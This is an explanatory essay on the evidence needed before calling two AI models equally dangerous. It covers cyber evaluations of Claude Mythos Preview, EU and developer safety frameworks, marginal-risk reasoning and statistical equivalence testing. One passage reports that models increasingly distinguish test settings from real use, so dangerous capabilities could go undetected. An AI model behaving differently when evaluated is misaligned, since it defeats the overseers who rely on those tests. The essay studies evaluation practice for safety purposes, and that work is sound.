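# What evidence should be required before claiming that two AI models have equal dangerous capabilities

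## What a claim of equal dangerous capability says

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers, governments and journalists often compare models on such abilities. A parity claim is a statement that two models have equal dangerous capabilities, in general or in one domain. Much of the trouble with parity claims comes from confusing equal test scores with equal danger. If two models score the same on a hacking test, that is an experimental result, and anyone with access to the models and the test can repeat the experiment. Whether the models are equally dangerous depends on what people could do with them in the world, which no single test can establish.

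### From equal scores to equal risk

Two further claims lie between those sentences, which makes four in all. Each calls for evidence about more of the world than the one before:

1. The models get equal scores on a test.
2. They have equal ability in a domain under full elicitation, meaning that testers have made a serious effort, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, to bring out everything each model can do.
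3. They give equal uplift to a given kind of user, where uplift is the improvement in what people achieve when they have the model.
4. They pose equal risk once safeguards, price and access count.

Two models can get the same score on a hacking test and still differ in hacking ability. Suppose two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, each solve 36 of the test's 40 exercises, which are short and mostly require textbook knowledge. When the testers move on to real software, with better tools and a larger computing budget, Alder finds flaws that nobody knew about and Birch finds none.

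In another version of the story, Birch also matches Alder on real software, but only inside a system of tools and prompts that took a specialist a month to build. Alder needs only a paragraph of plain instructions. A professional attacker gains about as much from either model, while a novice gains a good deal from Alder and almost nothing from Birch. Anyone claiming equal uplift therefore has to specify which kind of user they mean.

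Finally, suppose the specialist publishes the system and novices do equally well with both models. Alder's developer runs the model only on its own computers, checks who its customers are and blocks dangerous requests. Birch is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it, including by training away its refusals. The two models now give a novice the same help, but far more people can get that help from Birch.

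The four claims are ordered by how much the evidence has to cover, but one claim does not necessarily imply another. For example, a weaker model that anyone can download may pose the same risk as a stronger one available only to strictly vetted users, so equal risk does not show equal ability.

Developers already run evaluations that roughly match the four claims. The *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes benchmark evaluations, which score models against standardised criteria, from maximal capability evaluations, which look for the upper limit of an ability before the developer adds safeguards. It also describes uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not, and safeguard evaluations, which test what a user can still get once the safeguards are in place. A safeguard evaluation covers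 only part of a claim about risk, because testing the model doesn't measure its price or how many people can reach it.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration. They audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the testers had switched the reasoning on. Even a careful tester has to decide where "full" elicitation stops. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases it on the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is no clear boundary because some further improvement is always possible. In practice, a claim of equal ability means that the models are equally capable when used by an attacker with stated resources.

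A model's ability and the uplift it provides can differ widely, as they do in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates several kinds of help that a model might give towards a biological weapon. Help with information is large, and the tests for it are saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Help with design is substantial. Help with carrying out the whole chain of work is low and uncertain, and it does not rise steadily from one model to the next. Two models that tie on biological knowledge could therefore differ in what they would enable a person to make.

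### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the usual reference point for comparisons of cyber ability. The AI company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the access programme, reports that the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the members would move into a wider scheme, which has three tiers of access for security professionals and also covers its newer models.

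A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the model's cyber abilities as the main reason for the restriction, which the company's own safety policy did not require. Anthropic also judged Mythos Preview more capable than its earlier models at producing known types of chemical and biological weapons, but "effectively similar" for its overall risk assessment. The two judgements are consistent because the risk assessment relies on Anthropic's safeguards. Quoting only the words "effectively similar" would wrongly suggest that the models are equally capable.

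### Equal, at least as capable, no more capable

A comparison also has a direction. Let *a* be the new model's ability and *b* the reference model's, both on the same scale and in the same domain. The margin *m* is the largest difference that would not change the decision at hand.

| Claim about the new model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equal | −*m* ≤ *a* − *b* ≤ *m* |
| At least as capable | *a* − *b* ≥ −*m* |
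| No more capable | *a* − *b* ≤ *m* |

Equality is the other two claims together, and whoever asserts it takes on the burden of showing both.

People rarely need to show both that a new model is no stronger than a reference model and that it is no weaker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two ways a comparison can support a release. A developer can show that the new model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is similar to one that specific safeguards have made safe, provided the new model gets those safeguards too. Even the second option, which resembles a claim of equality, normally requires showing only that the new model is no stronger than the reference, because the same safeguards should still be enough if it is weaker.

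"At least as capable" supports a different argument, that holding back a model achieves little because people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Small models can recognise some of the flaws Mythos Preview found, which lends this argument some support.

The directions need different evidence because completing a task shows that a model can do it, whereas a failure may reflect a poor prompt, a missing tool or too small a budget rather than a lack of ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating results as lower bounds. An exception is a test that uses publicly known flaws, which can overstate the ability of a model that has memorised the answers. This is one reason why Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used previously unreported flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

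A claim that a new model is "at least as capable" as a reference model requires a lower bound on the new model's ability and an upper bound on the reference model's. A claimant can avoid needing the upper bound by limiting the claim to specific tasks the reference model has demonstrably done, then showing that the new model does them under the same conditions.

A claim that a new model is "no more capable" needs an upper bound on that model's capability, while a claim of equality needs upper and lower bounds for both models. Upper bounds are hard to establish because they require serious elicitation, tests hard enough that the model does not run out of tasks, and some assurance that it is not performing below its ability. That assurance has become harder to get. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish test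 settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### The stages of a cyberattack

"Ability in a domain" can cover several separate abilities, including at least three in cybersecurity. Vulnerability discovery means finding a security flaw in software. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* compares an exploit to a crowbar for breaking into a vulnerable system. Exploit chaining means combining several flaws or steps into an attack that none of them would allow alone.

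Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that automated testing and human reviewers had missed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that cloud providers use to keep customers' workloads separate, but failed to build a working exploit from it.

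The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them can be much larger in one model than in another. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, according to IAPS. But when Anthropic asked it to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was rerun. In the version of this test that the system card describes, some of the browser's normal defences were absent, so these figures don't show how many attacks would have worked on ordinary users. A model that matched Opus 4.6 at finding flaws could be as weak as Opus 4.6 at exploiting them, or as strong as Mythos Preview.

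A further difficulty is that attackers often have to chain flaws together, because many modern programs have several layers of defence and a single flaw often gets through only one. In one case Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a single attack on a web browser. Attackers also chain steps across a network, getting in, gaining further access and moving from machine to machine towards what they want. Human operators can spend days or weeks on one such campaign.

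### The instruments

Most comparisons rely on structured benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a defined goal and automatic scoring. In cybersecurity, the tasks are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden string from a vulnerable system. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that capture-the-flag exercises reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably.

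Near-perfect scores also make a benchmark useless for measuring differences between models, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, in each of ten trials. Another model could match that score and still be far less capable.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, ending with the extraction of sensitive data from a protected internal database. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of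 ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The result therefore supports a claim about small, weakly defended networks, and the Institute makes no firm claim about well-defended ones.

Each of these tests runs the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in a loop. IAPS notes that purpose-built systems have let less capable models outperform more powerful ones, so a test score measures the model and harness together.

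*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows how the harness and the choice of tasks complicate a comparison. The benchmark has 898 exploit-development tasks drawn from real flaws. The researchers switched off the models' safeguards and allowed two hours per task. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. But on tasks from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, GPT-5.5 solved 22 and Mythos Preview solved 12. The totals cannot show how much of Mythos Preview's overall lead comes from the model and how much from the harness, and they are weak evidence of which model an attacker targeting Linux would prefer.

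An uplift study measures how much access to a model improves people's performance. Researchers typically give one group the model and a control group other resources, such as web search, then set both the same tasks. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed to a success. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is good evidence that a non-expert can get such a result with the model, but these engineers worked at an AI company, and nobody measured how far they would have got with an older model.

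## Decisions that depend on the comparison

How much evidence a comparison needs depends on what people will do if they believe it. A journalist who wrongly reports that two models are equally good at hacking can print a correction. But if a developer skips outside testing because a new model looks no more dangerous than an old one, it may not discover its mistake until someone uses the model in an attack. If the developer has also published the model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

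### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a developer wants to skip a month of outside testing because its new model seems equal to one it already sells. If it accepts a false "equal", it releases a more dangerous model without the tests that might have caught the problem. If it accepts a false "different", it spends a month on testing it did not need. Let a false "equal" cost nine times as much as a false "different", and let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the models are equal. Acting on equality then has an expected cost of 9(1 − *p*), and refusing to act on it has an expected cost of *p*. Acting is cheaper when

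9(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 0.9.

Suppose acting on a false claim of equality causes a loss of 9, and refusing to act on a true one causes a loss of 1. At 80% confidence in the claim, the expected loss is 1.8 from acting and 0.8 from refusing, so refusing is better. At 95%, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so acting is better. For any other pair of losses, the confidence threshold for acting is the loss from a false "equal" divided by the sum of the two, so a ratio of 99 to 1 would require 99% confidence. Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true, which a statistical test at the 95% level does not supply by itself.

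The ratio reverses when the claim would justify a restriction. Suppose a government has restricted one model because of its hacking ability and is deciding whether to restrict another as equally capable. Wrongly calling the models equal would restrict a model that did not need it, a harm of 1, while wrongly calling them different would leave a dangerous model unrestricted, a harm of 9. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the two models are equal should therefore support the restriction, but should refuse to relax any safeguard based on the same comparison.

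These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. A restriction also keeps a model from defenders who would use it to find and fix flaws. Anyone who thinks that loss is as bad as the attacks the restriction prevents should set the threshold at 50%.

OpenAI already accepts weaker evidence when the result would be greater caution. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one such judgement about Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without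 human help.

### The EU's safe reference models

European Union rules allow a provider's duties to be relaxed based on a comparison between models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. These providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for reduced duties on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

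A model can serve as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
2. The provider making the comparison has enough insight into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, uses and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for any other model where the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the parameters.
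3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk from the model is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
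3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The provider must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information when it judges how much it knows about the reference model, the benchmark scores, and the known differences between the models.

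Despite the word "similarly", this is a one-sided, no-more-dangerous claim, and a new model that scores far below the reference passes easily.

The insight condition also rules out most comparisons between rivals. OpenAI could not use Claude Mythos Preview as a reference for GPT-5.5 unless Anthropic shared the model's parameters and much else. The rule is better suited to comparing models from the same developer. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it has a basis for treating Sonnet as no riskier than Opus.

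How strict the benchmark condition is depends largely on the "negligible" margin, for which the Code gives no figure. If two models have exactly equal ability and are compared on five independent benchmarks where exact ties are rare, the new model will score higher on at least one of them about 97% of the time by chance. Almost no equal model would therefore pass without some tolerance, but a generous tolerance would also let a somewhat stronger model pass.

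The condition also offers no protection when the benchmark is saturated, as Cybench is for Mythos Preview, because no successor could score higher. Requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude Cybench here if someone has built a harder test that is still light-weight. Days of open-ended work on real software would hardly count as light-weight. The third condition is meant as a backstop, but it covers only differences the provider knows about or has reason to suspect.

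Careless testing could help a new model qualify by lowering its score. Samwald and colleagues guard against this by applying their general evaluation standards to the benchmarks. These standards require testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

According to the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, for a risk on which the model qualifies, the provider does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates of that report. The provider must still assess the risks itself and report to the AI Office.

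The provider is the first to judge whether the models are comparable. Its report must explain how both models meet the conditions, and the AI Office can examine that explanation. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and the Office may allow up to 15 more working days for the full version. By then the provider has already acted on the comparison without the independent evaluators who might have found a mistake in it.

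A reference model can later lose its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risk is unacceptable. A provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. In the meantime, people can keep using the provider's model even though the main argument for its safety has failed.

### What developers may do when a rival releases a model

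Developers' own frameworks leave more room for comparisons with rivals. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded.

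OpenAI would judge all of this itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The announcement does not specify a test for showing that a rival's system is high-risk. The framework's own "High" level could serve as the standard, but two models at that level can differ considerably. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

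Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic's staff, notes that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

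The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's systems pose relatively less risk once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may use such an argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, but its risk report must then set out:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how much the comparison affected the decision
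- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve it too. This gives the claim more scrutiny, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

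Comparisons can also make Anthropic's duties stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying its own work if necessary. A model counts as highly capable here if it can automate AI research to a very high degree. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment like this applies.

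Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals' models as one factor among several. When one of the company's models reaches a capability level that calls for protection against misuse, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If a rival's model is at the same level and has less effective safeguards, Google DeepMind considers its own release less likely to add much risk. A similar comparison can lower the security it recommends for a model's parameters. An internal "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework sets no margin or required test for calling two models similarly capable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

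Both companies also compare new models with their own earlier ones to decide how much assessment to do. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may also run lighter versions of its dangerous capability tests. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. In each case, the developer itself judges how different the new model is, and has less work to do if it finds little difference.

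A developer is fairly well placed to show that a rival already offers the same ability. The hard part is putting an upper bound on its own model's ability, and nobody has better access to that model. Comparing safeguards is harder, because an outsider can try to get past a rival's refusals but cannot see how the rival monitors its users.

### The marginal-risk argument for open weights

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The idea matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users, close accounts or recall the model. A developer that wants to release a dangerous ability in this form has little else to point to. Its argument needs four premises:

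1. Developers should judge a release by the harm it adds, rather than by all the harm that people could do with the model.
2. People who would misuse the model can already get one that is at least as capable.
3. The release would not make the ability cheaper, easier to use or harder to control.
4. The existing model will remain available whatever the developer decides.

If all four hold, the release adds little risk and even modest benefits can justify it.

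A developer that claims people already have a dangerous capability through an existing model has to show that its own model is no more capable, even after others have trained the new model further. OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, for this reason.

Two models can be equally capable without being equally easy to control. An open-weight model, such as Birch in the earlier example, can reach people whom a hosted model's checks would stop. For this reason, Google DeepMind's version of the argument depends on the other model having few protections. Control can also differ between two open-weight models if one needs a data centre and the other runs on a laptop.

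Anthropic's word "unavoidably" concerns the premise about continued availability. Nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company can withdraw a hosted model or strengthen its safeguards. A model that a rival may release in six months is not yet available either. Software makers can use those months to fix flaws, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give them time to do so.

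The EU Code applies similar reasoning to theft. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's page, a provider need not follow the chapter's rules on securing a model if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. A model whose capabilities only equal those of the downloadable model does not qualify for this exemption.

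Critics of marginal-risk reasoning object that each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree that an increase of up to five points on a hacking scale is too small to matter, and each new open-weight model scores four points above the last. Every developer can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing. After six releases, anyone can download a model 24 points above the original, though nobody decided that the total increase was acceptable. Repeated statistical comparisons can drift in the same way if each uses the previous model as its baseline.

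Supporters of the argument reply that withholding what is already available protects nobody, because attackers will use the existing model while researchers and defenders lose the benefits of the new one. This is a good reply for a single release that meets all four premises. But it does not answer the objection, which is about the whole series of releases. Each release in the example did add four points, and developers could defend the later ones only because of the earlier ones.

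One remedy is to measure each model against a fixed baseline as well as against the latest release. The three companies do this in some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with known biological and chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI. Whether a model crosses one of these thresholds doesn't depend on how many rivals have already crossed it. The safeguards that follow can still weaken, because the companies allow comparisons with rivals when deciding which safeguards to apply. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the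 risk from other developers' models.

The EU Code may also limit the drift. Outside the exception for older models, a reference model must have completed the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues do not state whether a model that used the exemptions counts as having done so. Their rule for a lost reference describes the exempted steps as parts of the full assessment that the provider must then complete, which suggests that such a model does not count. If so, a provider could compare a second model with a fully assessed first one, but could not use the second as the reference for a third.

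## How to test for equality instead of failing to find a difference

None of these rules gives a numerical margin or states how many test runs a comparison needs. People often call two models equal because they found no statistically significant difference between the scores. But a significance test starts by assuming that the models are equal and checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject that assumption, and with only a few runs, hardly any result is.

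### What a non-significant result leaves open

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described GPT-5.5 as "nearly as good" as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. Part of the evidence came from The Last Ones, a cyber range built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), where GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small counts, gives a p-value of 1.0 for these results. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are equal, so the counts offer no evidence of a difference.

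The same test would usually miss a large difference too. Suppose one model's true success rate on the attack is 60% and another's is 30%. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test would find a significant difference at the 5% level in only about 12% of comparisons. Even 7 successes against 2 would not be significant (p ≈ 0.07). If developers could claim equality whenever they found no significant difference, they would have an incentive to run as few attempts as possible.

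The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the statistical margin of error. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a difference of ten points in either direction. The word "matches" in the headline implies there is no such difference.

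Drug regulators faced this problem decades ago, when makers of generic drugs had to show that a copy delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) examined the usual method of the time. Companies tested for a difference and concluded that the drugs were equivalent if they found none, provided the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference big enough to matter.

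Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that this method can fail a study for being more precise. In one of his examples, a difference of up to 20 units is acceptable, and a study that observes a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 passes. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. A more precise study that observes the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails, because the difference is now statistically significant.

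### The equivalence test

Schuirmann recommended a procedure that reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the two products differ by at least the margin unless the data rule that out. One test checks whether the first product could be better by the margin or more, and another checks whether it could be worse by that much. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the products count as equivalent within the margin.

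The two tests together amount to checking a single 90% confidence interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The level is 90% because each of the two tests may go wrong 5% of the time, which leaves 5% at each end. For two models with abilities *a* and *b*, the procedure is:

1. Before testing, fix the margin *m* and the number of runs.
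2. Run both models on the same test under the same conditions.
3. Calculate the 90% interval for the difference *a* − *b*.
4. Accept equality only if the whole interval lies between −*m* and *m*.

If the whole interval lies above *m* or below −*m*, the models differ by more than the margin. If it crosses either limit, the result is inconclusive. Schuirmann states that failing to show equivalence does not show a difference, and that another study could still establish equivalence.

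In his example, this procedure reverses both verdicts. The less precise study fails because its 90% interval, from −0.9 to 20.9, crosses the limit of 20. The more precise study passes because its interval, from 6.4 to 13.6, stays within the limit.

A claim that a new model *a* is no more dangerous than a reference model *b* needs only one of the two tests. The claim holds if the upper end of the 90% interval is below *m*, wherever the lower end is. If the lower end is above *m*, the new model is more capable by more than the margin. If the interval contains *m*, the result is again inconclusive.

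If the result is inconclusive, a developer that wants to drop a safeguard should keep it. A government has a lower threshold for acting, so it may still reasonably extend a restriction to a second model.

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, with and without several kinds of harness, and set an equivalence margin of two percentage points in advance. Two harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were significant but small enough to count as equivalent. Changing the question format lowered scores on a set of factual questions by 1.0 point. That effect was not significant, but Gringras could not establish equivalence either.

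Regulators routinely use Schuirmann's method. According to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*, authorities in the US, the EU and Japan require equivalence studies for generic drugs, typically with 18 to 60 healthy volunteers. Under the usual FDA limits, described in *Safety and Pharmacokinetic Assessment of Oral Proglumide in Those with Hepatic Impairment*, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must fall between 80% and 125%. For trials that measure whether a treatment works in patients, regulators normally use a 95% interval, which halves the error allowed at each end. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends 95% for computing research too.

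The probability that two models are equal after a pass at the 5% level depends partly on how likely equality seemed before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. Suppose someone thinks before testing that there is a 50% chance the models are equal, and that otherwise they differ by exactly the margin. If the test passes 80% of equal pairs and 5% of pairs that differ by the margin, a pass raises that 50% to 94%. Someone who starts at 20% ends up at only 80%. If the threshold for acting is 90%, as in the earlier example of skipped testing, the second person needs more evidence before acting.

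### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann writes that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician", because the choice depends on what a difference would do to patients. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of reteplase, a new clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that was compared with the existing treatment, streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase cut mortality by about 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 on a cautious reading. The clinical judgement was that a new drug could lose no more than half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a rise in mortality of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

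A developer could reason in the same way. Suppose it has good evidence that its safeguards are adequate for a model that completes a cyber range in 30% of attempts, and would remain adequate up to 50%. The new model could then score at most 20 percentage points higher before the argument for releasing it failed. A careful developer would set the margin lower, perhaps at 10 points, in case its analysis is wrong. Justifying the 50% is hard because it requires evidence about how scores on the range relate to harm outside it.

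The FDA guidance covers only whether a drug works. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers trials meant to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of side effects by an unacceptable amount. These trials are the closest medical counterpart to a claim that one AI model is no more dangerous than another. The margin in such a trial must be based on how much extra risk is acceptable.

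The EMA strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin after the trial has begun producing results. It also rejects choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin" when no feasible trial is large enough to exclude a difference that matters. In that case, researchers should admit that they cannot show what they wanted to. Likewise, a laboratory that can run each model only ten times should not choose a 40-point margin just because ten runs might be enough to meet it.

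Claims about AI models often come with no margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited claims that a compressed model, a version modified to cost less to run, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a numerical margin in advance.

The margin should also suit the models' success rates. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 7 points at its widest. The models would count as equal with a 10-point margin, but the result would be inconclusive with a 5-point one. Ten points is very generous here, since a model could solve almost 75% more tasks than GPT-5.5 and still be within the margin.

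A well-chosen margin doesn't help if the test is too insensitive to detect a difference. Suppose two models have true success rates of 60% and 40%, but a fault in the harness makes half of all runs fail. The measured rates would be 30% and 20%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 10. The FDA warns that sloppy work makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, whereas in an ordinary trial it tends to hide a real benefit. Medical trials can guard against this by including a placebo group and checking for a measurable difference between the established drug and the placebo. Testers of AI models can likewise include a model they already know to be weaker. For example, they can use Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, where the AI Security Institute found that it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22.

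### Ten runs per model

The statistician Robert Newcombe's method for calculating an interval for the difference between two success rates works reasonably well with small counts. It starts with a separate interval for each model, calculated with Wilson's standard formula. At the 90% level, 3 successes in 10 give a range from 12.7% to 55.8%, and 2 in 10 give a range from 6.9% to 45.9%.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the observed rates, *l*₁ and *l*₂ the lower ends of their ranges, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ the upper ends. With *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₂, the interval for the difference runs

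from *d* − √[(*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²] to *d* + √[(*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²].

For the counts in the press, with Mythos Preview as the first model, this gives, in percentage points:

- lower end: 10 − √(17.3² + 25.9²) = 10 − 31 = −21
- upper end: 10 + √(25.8² + 13.1²) = 10 + 29 = +39

GPT-5.5 could therefore be anywhere from 39 points worse to 21 points better than Mythos Preview on this range. The result would support equality only with a margin of about 40 points.

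AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later counts. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the model saved at one point in its training) succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, and AISI doesn't explain the change from 2. The interval for the difference now runs from −6 to +57 points. Fisher's test still finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.37), although Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5.

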